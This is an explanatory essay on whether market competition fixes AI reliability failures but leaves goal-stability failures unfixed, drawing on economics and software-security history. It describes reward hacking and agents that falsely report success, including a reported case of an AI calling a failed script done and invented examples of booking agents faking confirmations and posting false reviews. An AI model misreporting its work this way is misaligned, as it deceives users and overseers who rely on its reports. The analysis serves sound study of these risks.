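# Whether competitive pressure fixes reliability failures but leaves goal-stability failures unfixed

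## What does the claim say, and what are reliability and goal-stability failures?

Competitive pressure, the prospect of losing sales, standing or battles to a rival, gives a firm or an army a reason to fix whatever makes its systems perform badly. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) safety argue that this pressure fixes AI systems that do their tasks badly but does much less to fix systems that pursue the wrong aim. Whether they are right affects where public and charitable money should go. If competition will fix both kinds of system anyway, outside money adds little. If it fixes only the unreliable ones, someone other than the sellers has to pay for work on the rest.

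Most of the argument is about agents, which are AI models that use tools to take actions over many steps. An agent can browse websites, run code or spend money, while a plain chatbot only answers questions.

### The two kinds of failure

In a reliability failure, the system is aimed at the assigned task but does it wrongly, inconsistently or not at all. For example, an agent that books flights might book the right one nine times in ten and otherwise pick the wrong date or airport. Nothing in the agent favours wrong flights, and a second attempt would probably succeed.

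In a goal-stability failure, the system acts on an aim that departs from the one its user or maker gave it, whether during a task, under pressure or when circumstances change. "Aim" here means only the outcome that the behaviour serves, without implying that software wants anything. Suppose an airline's website rejects a payment, and the agent tells the traveller that it has booked the seat. Its developers had scored it in training on reports of success without checking for a ticket, and training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score. The term includes "stability" because the aim often looks right while the task is easy but departs from the assigned one when something goes wrong, such as a failed payment. Two common forms are goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from its assigned goal over a long task, and reward hacking, in which it gets a high score in a way the scorer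 did not intend, such as by rigging a test.

The false booking is invented, but similar things have happened. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes having an AI set up some computers with an existing script. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the AI reported the job as done. Greenblatt concedes that in many such cases it is unclear how much of the problem lies in the system's aims and how much in its abilities. One rough way to tell them apart is to imagine the same agent with more skill and the same training signal. A more skilled agent would book fewer wrong flights. A more skilled dishonest agent would also have fewer failed payments to hide, but its remaining false confirmations would be more convincing.

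### Bias and variance

Statistics offers a way to put numbers on a similar distinction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split the errors of AI models with a standard formula:

ERROR = BIAS² + VARIANCE

Bias is the gap between a model's average answer and the right answer. Variance is the scatter of its individual answers around that average. To measure them, the researchers gave the same model the same task at least 30 times and calculated the share of the total error that came from variance. They call this share error-incoherence, and it ranges from 0, where every error is consistent, to 1, where none is.

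Two models with the same error rate can differ in how they err. For example, two models could take a test of ten questions, each with four options, where A is always right. A scattering model chooses A 70% of the time on every question and B, C and D 10% of the time each. A fixed model always chooses A on seven of the questions and always chooses B on the other three. Both are wrong 30% of the time.

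Hägele and colleagues used several versions of the formula, and the Brier score is the easiest to calculate by hand. It represents each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, so A is (1, 0, 0, 0). The error is the sum of the squared differences from the right answer. A right answer therefore scores 0, while a wrong one scores 2 because it differs from the right answer by 1 in two places. Each model is wrong 30% of the time, so its average error is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6.

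The scattering model's average answer to any question is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Its squared bias is 0.3² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.12, which leaves 0.48 for variance. The fixed model always gives the same answer to a given question, so its variance is zero. Its squared bias is 2 on each of the three questions it gets wrong, which averages to 0.6 over all ten.

| Model | Error rate | Error | Bias² | Variance | Share of error from variance |
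|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering | 30% | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 80% |
| Fixed | 30% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0% |

Asking the scattering model each question a hundred times and taking the most common answer almost always gives the right answer, but the fixed model will miss the same three questions however often it is asked. Repetition is an easy way to correct scattered errors on a quiz, but it works poorly for an agent that has already spent the traveller's money.

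Variance resembles unreliability because the flight agent that errs one time in ten behaves like the scattering model. Bias resembles a wrong goal because a system pulled steadily towards some other outcome behaves like the fixed model. Hägele and colleagues read the terms this way, likening failures dominated by variance to industrial accidents. They found that variance made up a larger share of the error as models reasoned for longer.

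The match is loose, however. The fixed model may be biased only because it learned three false facts, in which case it is aimed at the right answer but consistently misses it.

The formula can also count errors from a wrong goal as noise. Suppose that on each question a model gives the right answer 70% of the time and falsely reports success the other 30%. The squared bias is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 and the variance is 0.42. Variance therefore makes up 70% of the error, although every error is the same false report. An agent that misreports only when a payment fails would look much like this to anyone who did not know about the payments.

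Bias is defined relative to a target, and the target may be wrong. Hägele and colleagues therefore divide bias into two parts: the gap between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. The false booking falls in the second gap, because the agent does exactly what its training rewarded and so has zero error against the training score. Hägele and colleagues did not think this gap affected their own tasks much, but they worry that where developers specify objectives poorly, it will become the main source of error as models grow more capable and the other sources shrink.

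### The claim in two halves

The claim is that competitive pressure fixes reliability failures and that it leaves goal-stability failures unfixed. Either half can be true without the other. Competition would fix both kinds of failure if customers caught false bookings as quickly as wrong ones and changed supplier over them. It might also fix neither, because a maker can tolerate a frequent fault if buyers cannot tell which rival's product has fewer faults.

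The argument usually depends on the private return to a fix, meaning what the maker gains, or avoids losing, by repairing a defect. A traveller with a ticket for the wrong day complains and may go elsewhere, so the maker has a reason to act. Third-party harm, which economists call an externality, falls on someone who neither made nor bought the product, and it doesn't directly lose the maker a sale. Delayed harm appears long after the decision that caused it, when the sale is complete and the people responsible may have moved on.

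This reasoning depends on whom a failure harms and when, not on whether it involves goals, so it would apply equally to a leaking pipe. The claim that competition leaves goal-stability failures unfixed needs the further premise that these failures mostly harm outsiders or mostly cause harm late.

Schneier on Security's *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) makes a similar distinction. An AI assistant could give a doctor more time with each patient, or the practice's managers could give that doctor five times as many patients and fire four colleagues. The technology is the same in both cases, and market incentives determine which one happens. The table below likewise separates the kind of failure from who bears the harm, with an invented example about the flight-booking agent in each cell.

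| Who pays, and when | Reliability failure | Goal-stability failure |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer, at once | The agent books Tuesday's flight instead of Monday's, and the traveller sees the wrong date in the confirmation. | The agent has orders only to compare fares but buys a ticket, and the charge reaches the traveller's card that day. |
| The buyer, later | The agent mistypes a passport number, and the traveller finds out at the border months afterwards. | The agent reports a booking it never made, and the traveller finds out at the airport months afterwards. |
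| Outsiders, at once | A stuck agent sends a small hotel thousands of requests, and the hotel's website goes down. | To raise its success score, the agent holds rooms under invented names, and hotels turn other guests away. |
| Outsiders, later | The agent leaves a fellow passenger's passport scan on an open web page, and a thief uses it a year later. | An agent whose training rewarded bookings posts false hotel reviews, and strangers rely on them for years. |

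Every cell in the table contains an example, so the kind of failure does not determine who is harmed. If sellers quickly stop their agents from making unauthorised purchases, they have fixed a goal-stability failure in the top row, where the buyer notices at once, but this is little evidence about false reviews. If sellers neglect exposed passport scans, that supports the economic reasoning but counts against the claim, as worded, that competitive pressure fixes reliability failures.

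The two questions are still linked through concealment. A wrong date shows up in the confirmation, but an agent that reports success regardless hides the error until the traveller reaches the airport. So a system that aims at looking successful tends to delay consequences that would otherwise be immediate. This is probably the best reason to expect goal-stability failures to be concentrated in the lower rows, though it would take evidence to show how strongly.

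### Where the claim comes from

Much of the argument appeared in a web forum exchange in 2023. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an AI researcher, began it on 29 March by posting *Want to win the AGI race?* under the name leopold. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The essay advised anyone racing to build it to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

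Aschenbrenner reasoned that society would not let a company deploy a system that many experts thought might destroy humanity. The public response would probably be clumsy, as it was to covid, but intense, and it could block deployment until the developer had a convincing solution. His argument did not depend on fear of extinction, since no company could deploy a model across the economy without some assurance that it would obey the law. Even if alignment were the obstacle in only half of the possible futures, it would still be very valuable commercially.

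The replies to *Want to win the AGI race?* contain an early version of the claim that competition leaves goal-stability failures unfixed. A commenter whom others call Akash agreed that safety has commercial value, but expected this to produce systems that appear to do what users want. Akash saw making systems actually do what users want, and keep doing it as they grow more powerful, as a different task, and thought the market would not pay for the hardest parts. Akash expected companies to work on preventing embarrassing chatbot behavior, using methods that might fail on more powerful systems. Akash also feared that attention to the problems that limit profits would lead people to mistake apparent safety for real safety.

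Another participant defended Aschenbrenner, arguing that the essay relied on more than consumer demand. Governments, the press and industry standards, the participant said, would add constraints, including tests harder to fool than an ordinary customer. This is a substantial point, but it concerns pressures other than competition. A law against releasing misaligned models may well work, but that would not show that competition had solved the problem. Another commenter estimated about a 25% chance that obvious failures would force developers to solve the harder problem.

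Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) make the economic part of the claim in the *International AI Safety Report*, a research review that more than 100 experts helped to guide. Under the heading of market failures, they write that private actors have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. They add that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. For example, when people use an AI system to make intimate images of others without consent, the victims suffer psychological and social harm that is not included in the cost of developing the product.

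On this account, competition can make matters worse. A company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious rival, and governments that see AI as a strategic asset face a similar trade-off. Courts might make the makers pay for some of the harm, but Bengio and colleagues are uncertain whether existing liability law can do this. Harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, and responsibility is spread among model developers, application builders, deployers and users.

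The passage supports the rows of the table but doesn't address its columns. Its leading example, a system that produces an intimate image on request, is neither a reliability failure nor a goal-stability failure, because the system is doing what its user asked. Elsewhere the review lists "reliability challenges" and "loss of control" as separate kinds of malfunction, but its discussion of market failures does not suggest that incentives are weaker for one than for the other.

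In an essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt predicts that the kinds of AI misbehaviour that are easier to notice and measure will improve fairly quickly by default. He is "somewhat skeptical" that commercial incentives alone will deal with the kinds that are harder to measure, though he says he is unsure. He distinguishes goal-stability failures that customers can detect from those they cannot, so his position is narrower and easier to defend than the claim that competition leaves goal-stability failures in general unfixed. Rinehart (2026) is more optimistic about the market, arguing in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the pressure to release new models has created powerful incentives to build better alignment tools.

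## When does competition make a seller fix a defect?

Competition lets buyers switch sellers, but they leave over a defect only if they know about it. Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Clothes are a search good, because a shopper can inspect them before paying. Wine is an experience good, because the buyer learns its quality by drinking it. With a credence good, a term that Darby and Karni introduced in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), the buyer may be unable to judge quality even afterwards. A driver whose car runs again after a repair cannot tell whether the mechanic replaced more parts than necessary. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter also count software provision as a credence good in *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011).

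A traveller can check some qualities of a flight-booking agent more easily than others. They can see its price before subscribing and will notice soon after using it if it books the wrong date, but they may never learn whether it compared all the fares or stopped at the first acceptable one.

### Hidden quality and reputation

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) worked out what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. His central example, put into dollars, is a market for used cars whose values to their owners are spread evenly from $0 to $2,000. Any buyer would value a car at one and a half times what it is worth to its owner, so every car ought to change hands.

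Suppose buyers offer $1,000. Only owners who value their cars at $1,000 or less will accept, so the average car on offer is worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer. Buyers who work this out lower their offer to $750, owners of the better cars withdraw them, and the average value falls again. At every price, the average car on offer is worth less to buyers than that price, so nobody trades.

The same reasoning applies to repairing a defect. If two firms sell agents that look alike and one spends 10 to remove a hidden fault, buyers will still pay both firms the same price. The careful firm is 10 worse off, and the harder the two compete on price, the less it can afford the repair.

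When buyers can discover a defect by using the product, the prospect of repeat sales can make the seller fix it. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, showed that a seller will keep its promises if the price is far enough above cost that it would lose more in future sales than it would gain by cheating. For example, suppose a seller makes one sale a year at a profit margin of m, can save 10 on a sale by skimping, and values each year's profit at 0.8 times the previous year's. If buyers notice the skimping before their next purchase and leave for good, the seller gains 10 once but loses m every year from then on. Those lost margins are worth 0.8m + 0.64m + ... = 4m today, so the seller does better by being honest if m is more than 2.5.

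If buyers take five years longer to notice the defect, the seller can skimp six times before they leave, and the margin has to be about 28 to deter the seller from skimping. If buyers never notice, no margin is high enough to deter it.

Competition can both strengthen and weaken a seller's incentive to fix a defect. It lets buyers leave, but it also pushes prices down towards cost, and a seller with no margin loses nothing when a buyer goes. Klein and Leffler point out that the price needed to keep a seller honest is generally higher than the price under perfect competition.

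In laboratory markets, competition can build trust, but competition on price can make the market less efficient. *Competition fosters trust* (Huck, Lünser and Tyran, 2012) had people play a game in which one player decides whether to trust another, who can then cheat. Letting players build a reputation quadrupled efficiency, but only to a third of the ideal. Competition combined with a little information almost eliminated the trust problem. *Price competition and reputation in markets for experience goods*, also by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, let sellers compete on price too. Buyers still did better than they would have with a monopolist, but efficiency fell because buyers gave too little attention to reputations for quality.

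Competition did less to fix defects in credence goods. Dulleck and colleagues ran an experiment with 936 people. Each buyer needed either a cheap treatment or an expensive one, and only the seller knew which. With no rules and no choice of seller, 53% of the buyers who needed the expensive treatment got the cheap one. When buyers could choose among several sellers, the average price they paid fell from 7.08 to 5.35 units and many more of them traded. The share of undertreated buyers went from 53% to 73%, but the change was not statistically significant.

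A rule obliging sellers to provide a sufficient treatment worked far better, raising efficiency from 18% to 84% without competition and from 13% to 92% with it. Competition did help in one setting without that rule. Undertreatment was 60% when buyers could only verify which treatment they had received, but 36% when they could also recognise sellers from earlier rounds and choose among them. About a quarter of sellers in the market without rules treated every buyer properly even without an incentive.

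These buyers at least learned from their earnings whether a treatment had worked, which the user of an AI agent may not. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) also gives a theoretical reason for pessimism, since its model of a competitive market has no equilibrium free of fraud. AI companies already sell a kind of credence good when they bill by the token, a fragment of text that the company itself counts. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) argues that sellers have a significant incentive to overcharge, and that the market increasingly consists of small providers with less reputation to lose.

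### Effort moves to what buyers measure

A seller whose buyers notice some failures and miss others has to decide which ones its engineers should work on. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this kind of choice for a worker who divides effort between two tasks, one easy to measure and one hard. They showed that stronger rewards for the measurable task can draw effort away from the other. For instance, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect whatever the tests don't measure. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do best to weaken the reward for the task it can measure.

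Suppose an AI company has 15 engineers and does best by dividing them in proportion to the revenue each kind of work brings in. Work on visible errors brings in twice as much as work on hidden ones, so the company assigns 10 engineers to visible errors and 5 to hidden ones. Then a rival arrives and doubles the revenue at stake in visible errors. The ratio is now four to one, so the company changes the split to 12 and 3. Competition has reduced the work on hidden errors, even though those errors matter as much as before. This result depends on the number of engineers being fixed. A company that can hire freely could add people to one kind of work without taking them from the other.

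### What a fix is worth to its maker

Harm to people other than the buyer does not directly reduce a seller's sales, and a seller that prevents it can lose customers to competitors. A seller that pays to stop its agent posting false hotel reviews has to charge more than a rival that does not, and most travellers will probably choose the cheaper agent.

A rough formula can combine these considerations. It is an illustration, not a published model, and all its numbers are invented:

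PRIVATE RETURN TO A FIX = H × b × d × a × s × δ^t

The table defines each term and gives its value for two defects, each of which would cost 10 to fix.

| Term | Meaning | Defect A | Defect B |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | Total harm that the defect causes | 50 | 500 |
| b | Share of the harm that falls on buyers | 1 | 0.1 |
| d | Chance that buyers notice it | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| a | Chance that they trace it to the maker | 0.9 | 0.5 |
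| δ | Value today of 1 unit a year from now | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| t | Years until the harm appears | 0 | 5 |
| Private return if s = 0.2 (few rivals) | | 7.2 | 0.5 |
| Private return if s = 0.8 (many rivals) | | 28.8 | 2.0 |

The remaining term, s, is the share of the buyers' traced loss that the maker bears as lost sales. It is larger when buyers can switch to rival makers. With few rivals, fixing Defect A would return 7.2, less than the fix costs. With many rivals, the return is 50 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 28.8, so the maker fixes it.

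Defect B does ten times as much harm, but fixing it returns only about 2 even with many rivals. Raising s to its maximum of 1 would increase the return to about 2.5, so no amount of competition would get the defect fixed. The fix would still be well worth making for society, since 500 units of harm in five years are equivalent to 164 today at the same discount rate.

Under the same formula, if the harm from Defect B appeared at once, the return would rise to 6, which is still too little. It would rise to about 13 if buyers always noticed the defect and traced it to the maker, and to nearly 20 if the maker had to answer for harm to outsiders as fully as for harm to buyers.

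The formula treats reliability failures and goal-stability failures alike, but an agent that conceals its failures lowers d and raises t. Suppose the agent hides Defect A by reporting success, so that buyers have a 0.2 chance of noticing it, and those who do find out a year later. With many rivals, the return on fixing it falls from 28.8 to about 5.8, and the seller leaves in place a defect that competition would otherwise have made it fix.

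The maker may also find hiding a defect more profitable than fixing it. Suppose it could spend 2 to make Defect A harder to notice, cutting d from 0.8 to 0.2. With many rivals, this would save 21.6 in lost sales, for a net gain of 19.6. Fixing the defect would save 28.8 at a cost of 10, for a net gain of 18.8. Akash described a similar fear in the 2023 exchange, that companies would learn to make systems that appear to do what users want.

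The formula leaves out the law, the press and the consciences of the maker's employees, all of which can get a defect fixed. In the formula, competition also always raises s, although sellers with very thin margins have little to lose.

### Competing firms and their supplier

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI supply chain in which one company provides a model and several competing firms build products on it. A firm might be a travel agency whose chatbot sometimes gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each firm then negotiates a fee, decides how much further training to pay for, and chooses how much to sell. More training data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. Accidents harm the firms through lost reputation or fines, but do not directly harm the provider.

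In this model the competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the profit of the whole industry. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, which is a gain for that firm but largely cancels out across the industry. Tsoy's formulas imply that a given cut in one firm's costs is worth more to that firm than to the industry by a factor of

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

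where m is the number of firms and γ measures how similar their products are, from near 0 for unrelated products to near 1 for almost identical ones. With five firms and γ = 0.5, the factor is 3.5 / 1.5, or about 2.3.

That result compares competing firms with firms that coordinate, so it does not show that adding rivals makes products safer. An extra competitor lowers each firm's profits, so less safety training, from any source, is worth paying for. When there are few firms, total safety investment can fall as more enter. It rises again once there are many, because the provider then has more customers who will pay for a safer model.

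The provider may invest too little even by the industry's own standard, because it pays the full cost of its safety training but recovers only part of the benefit through fees. The firms would gain as a group by paying it to do more, but they negotiate separately and so don't make such a deal. In an informal extension with several providers, competition lowers fees but leaves safety investment unchanged. This is a reason to doubt that competition between the large AI developers, which are in the provider's position, would increase safety investment much.

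Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that more training data reliably reduces. The responsible firm also bears a loss immediately after every accident. In the formula above, this means somebody has already noticed the defect and traced it, and there is no delay. The model is therefore good evidence about failures like Defect A but provides little evidence about those like Defect B. Its main measure of welfare also omits direct harm to consumers. When an appendix includes that harm, the best level of safety investment may, surprisingly, be lower, because safer AI is cheaper to use and firms sell more of it, which can increase the total number of accidents.

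### AIs with different biases

In Tsoy's model, accidents are errors that more training reduces. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where every available AI serves a somewhat different aim from its user's. It gives conditions under which the user can still do almost as well as with a perfectly aligned AI.

Their example is a doctor who consults AIs that drug companies have built or sponsored. Each company wants the patient to be treated well but also wants its own drug prescribed. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers for a patient who would do slightly better on Drug X.

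| Prescription | Benefit to patient | Value to maker of X | Value to maker of Y | Average for the two makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Drug Y | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Neither company shares the doctor's preferences, but the average of the two matches them exactly because their biases cancel. Collina and colleagues require only that some weighted average of the companies' preferences, shifted by a constant if needed, is within ε of the user's. In one version of the model, the user tries all the AIs and picks the best. The user then does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned AI at any equilibrium, meaning that no company can gain by changing its AI while the others keep theirs.

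The proof relies on the fact that any company could switch to a perfectly aligned AI, which a user who was doing badly would choose. At an equilibrium no company gains by switching, so each must do at least as well now as it would if the user got honest advice. The same must hold for any weighted average of the companies' payoffs. One such average nearly matches the user's own payoff, so the user cannot be doing much worse than with honest advice. In the example, if the doctor were wrongly prescribing Drug Y, the maker of Drug X could raise its payoff from 0.3 to 0.8 by offering an honest AI.

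The companies in this model care what the user does, whether or not the user picks their AI. They compete to influence the user's decision, whereas the formula models competition through lost sales.

Collina and colleagues also tested whether biases cancel in practice. A language model rated 1,000 ethical scenarios using one prompt to represent the user and 100 reworded prompts to represent imperfect AIs. The best weighted combination of the AIs had about 52% less squared error than the best single AI. The reduction was over 70% for film ratings, where real people's scores represented the user. The weights mattered, since a simple average did poorly.

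All 100 stand-ins came from the same underlying model, though, so they are weak evidence about products from different companies. The result also gives little protection against a bias that all the companies share. Suppose each company has the user's preferences, except that it gains an extra 0.2 whenever the user accepts the AI's work unchecked. Every weighted average then contains the same 0.2. The smallest possible ε is 0.1, so the guarantee allows the user to lose up to 0.2. Developers who train their systems on similar measures of apparent success could easily share such a bias, which is the main reason to doubt that the result covers goal-stability failures in general.

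The model also assumes that users can work out how well each AI serves them, which they cannot do with a credence good. It includes only one user and the AI companies, so it cannot show whether competition protects outsiders. For example, a traveller and an agent's maker might both be content with false hotel reviews.

In a follow-up with more users, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) find that a similar guarantee holds for everyone if companies can tailor their AIs to each user. If each company must offer everyone the same AI, the guarantee can fail under the same conditions. A company may withhold information from all its users to stop some of them from making a choice it dislikes, and in some equilibria users learn essentially nothing useful. A stricter condition on the companies' preferences, with some further assumptions,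 restores the guarantee.

### Does a more capable agent serve its user worse?

Economists have long studied agency, or what happens when one person hires another whose work is hard to observe. The economist Robin Hanson used this research to criticise a prediction by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano expected machine learning to widen the gap between goals that are easy to measure over short periods and goals that are not. For example, companies would deliver value as measured by profit, but would eventually earn that profit mostly by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators.

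In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson accepts that agents who know things their employers don't can earn extra income, which economists call agency rents. But he knows of no support in the literature for the idea that these problems become catastrophic as agents grow more capable. Most models already assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents in them are typically modest and the failures limited. Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old monarch who needs someone to manage the kingdom. He argues that it is far from obvious the child would do worse by choosing from a more capable pool of candidates. He thinks anyone who claims AI is different should have to show why.

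Christiano has replied that his prediction needs only ordinary rents. Accumulating across many AI systems, these could gradually give the systems a large share of the world's wealth and influence. People might be richer but have less say over the future, and they could lose outright if a conflict followed.

The microeconomist Daniel Garrett points out another limitation of models of agency, which is that they usually assume the employer knows every action the agent could take. An employer who overlooks a harmful way of reaching a target may end up paying the agent to do harm. Garrett suggests that theorists have given this case little attention because the conclusion is so obvious, and he warns against reading their models as proof that it cannot happen. Reward hacking fits his description well, because whoever designed the scoring failed to anticipate a way of getting a high score.

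Hanson is probably right that greater ability alone need not make an agent serve its user worse. But he also says agency is harder when actions are hidden, information about results is noisy, or agents can easily coordinate. At least the first two conditions would apply to an AI agent doing work that its user cannot check. Competition helps most when users can compare the agents' results. It would help much less if the rival agents all ran on a few similar models, because they might make the same false report, and a second opinion would then only confirm it.

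## Which software flaws did competition fix?

Software is a good first test of the claim because the same program can have defects that buyers notice at once and defects they may never notice. A crash interrupts whoever is using the program. A security hole, a flaw that lets an attacker make the program do something its maker did not intend, may do no harm for years, and the eventual victim may never have bought the program.

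Crashes and security holes are both reliability failures, since no part of an ordinary word processor works towards an outcome its makers didn't choose. Comparing them shows that whether competition fixes a failure depends heavily on who bears the losses and when. The comparison doesn't show whether goal-stability failures are harder to fix.

### Why insecure software could win

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that bad incentives cause insecure software at least as much as bad engineering does. He pointed to three features of software markets. A product becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it, the first copy costs a great deal to make while later copies cost almost nothing, and switching products is expensive for customers. Together these features tend to leave one firm dominant, so a seller gains more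 by releasing a product early than by making it secure.

Suppose two firms are competing for a market worth 1,000 to the winner. A firm that ships now has a 50% chance of winning, and if it wins, it will later lose 100 to security problems, so its expected gain is 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = 450. If it spends six months securing the product first, it avoids that loss, but its chance of winning falls to 30% and its expected gain to 300. These invented numbers illustrate why Anderson called it "perfectly rational" to ship on Tuesday and get the product right by version 3. In the private-return formula, competition can only make a fix more worthwhile, but here it also raises the cost of the fix, because the delay may lose the firm the whole market.

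Anderson's second reason is that a platform such as Windows cannot win without programmers who write applications for it, and compulsory security features make those programmers' work harder. Sellers therefore left security out or made it easy to bypass, and users bore much of the resulting burden.

Ross Anderson's best evidence that incentives matter comes from cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security, because they spent it more effectively. The technology was much the same in all four countries, and the main difference was who paid for a failure.

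### Microsoft changes its priorities

Microsoft's history fits Anderson's account fairly well. In 2001 Code Red and Nimda, two worms (programs that spread between computers by themselves), infected large numbers of web servers running Microsoft software. They harmed paying customers quickly and in public. The research firm Gartner advised companies hit by both to look into rival web servers, and one of them, Apache, was free. In January 2002 Bill Gates told employees in a memo to put security ahead of new features. Microsoft then halted most work on Windows for about two months while thousands of engineers looked for security flaws in the existing code.

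The results took longer to appear. The Slammer and Blaster worms spread widely in 2003 because many customers had not installed the patches Microsoft had already released for the flaws the worms exploited. In 2004 Microsoft released a Windows XP update that turned on the firewall by default, and the company began requiring security reviews for most of its products.

Competition probably helped, since business customers had noticed the problem and could buy other servers. But Microsoft also improved the security of desktop Windows, which had no rival of comparable size, and did so after it had won that market. This order follows from Anderson's argument, because by then Microsoft had to worry about angry customers rather than about being first.

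### Rivals, publicity and patching speed

Better evidence comes from comparing many flaws. Different companies' products often share a flaw, for instance because they contain the same code, and some flaws affect more companies than others. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) used this variation to estimate how competition affects the time a vendor takes to release a patch. It found that vendors patched faster when direct rivals shared the flaw, and also when companies in other markets did. Fear of losing sales does not easily explain the second effect. A likely explanation is that the first company to publish a patch reveals the flaw to attackers, which puts the other affected companies' customers at greater risk.

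Software vendors sometimes patch faster when they have fewer rivals. Jo (2024), in *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security*, studied ten years of browser patches and found that vendors responded faster in more concentrated markets, although the effect weakened when one vendor was too dominant. Browsers are free, so their makers compete on quality and earn money from advertising. A browser maker with many users has more advertising income to protect, which may make up for the weaker pressure from rivals.

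Both studies concern flaws that somebody had already found. In the 1990s, researchers who reported flaws privately often complained that vendors ignored them, and some began publishing the details. Organisations later set deadlines, after which they would publish whether or not a patch was ready. The CERT Coordination Center, a clearing house for vulnerability reports at Carnegie Mellon University, adopted a 45-day limit in 2000, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has generally given vendors 90 days since 2014.

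Publishing a flaw changes two terms in the private-return formula, because more buyers know about the flaw and attackers who read the notice are likely to cause harm sooner. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Disclosure also let customers compare how quickly vendors responded. This made competition more useful, but the disclosures came mostly from outside researchers rather than from competition, and they also helped some attackers.

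Fast patching is also far from enough to make a product secure. Anderson imagined a large program with a million bugs, each taking an average of a billion hours of testing to appear. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender with 10 million hours will find about 10,000, but that is only 1% of the total, so the attacker's bug is very probably not among them. (Anderson's paper gives 100,000 bugs and a 10% chance that the defender has found the attacker's bug, both ten times what his own inputs imply.) He noted that one fix might remove many bugs, which is a reason to prefer design changes to a long series of patches. A customer who sees prompt patches can't easily tell whether the vendor is paying for design changes or just for more patches.

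### Mirai and CrowdStrike

The Mirai botnet, a collection of hijacked devices that an attacker controlled together, exploited a security flaw that the devices' owners had almost no reason to care about. In 2016 Mirai took over internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers by trying about 60 common factory-set usernames and passwords. Researchers later estimated that it held around 600,000 devices at its peak. On 21 October that year, attackers used it to flood Dyn, a company whose servers helped browsers find websites, with traffic, which made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach.

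A camera infected with Mirai still worked for its owner. Restarting it removed the malware, but the same password would soon let it back in. Anderson reports that in 2000, after an earlier wave of attacks from hijacked computers, the economist Hal Varian argued that users might happily spend $100 to protect themselves but were unlikely to spend even $1 to stop their machines from attacking Amazon or Microsoft. Varian proposed charging the operators of the networks the attacks came from, who could then put pressure on their customers.

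Makers could have prevented most of the infections by giving each device its own password. One Chinese supplier recalled some cameras after the attack, but the general fix came from legislators. California has required better protection for connected devices since 2020, and Britain banned shared default passwords on consumer devices in April 2024, more than seven years after the attack on Dyn.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Customers noticed within minutes, and CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but most of those stuck in a cycle of crashes needed someone to restart them and delete a file by hand. Customers' own technicians did much of this work. Six days later CrowdStrike reported that about 97% of the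 affected type of software was running again. It later began releasing such updates in stages and gave customers more control over when they received them.

CrowdStrike therefore responded in little more than an hour to a failure that its buyers felt at once, while the password problem lasted for years. The companies differed in more than their incentives, since CrowdStrike could send a correction to every customer machine that still worked, whereas many camera makers had no good way to update what they had sold. Most of CrowdStrike's customers stayed, and the company reported keeping about 97% of its subscription revenue in the following months. Fear of losing customers, along with lawsuits and public embarrassment, seems to have been enough to make it respond.

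Competition did not prevent the outage, though. CrowdStrike had been sending this kind of update to all its customers at once, and few buyers would have known to ask about that before July 2024. The visible crash resulted from a testing and release practice that was about as hard for buyers to judge as a security hole.

### Code written by AI

AI agents now write a large amount of software, and many users accept it without reading it, a practice known as vibe coding. This gives researchers a cleaner test than Microsoft's history does. They can give an agent a task, then run two hidden sets of tests on its program, one to check whether it works and another to attack it. Buyers can easily check for themselves whether a program works, but they rarely test it against attacks.

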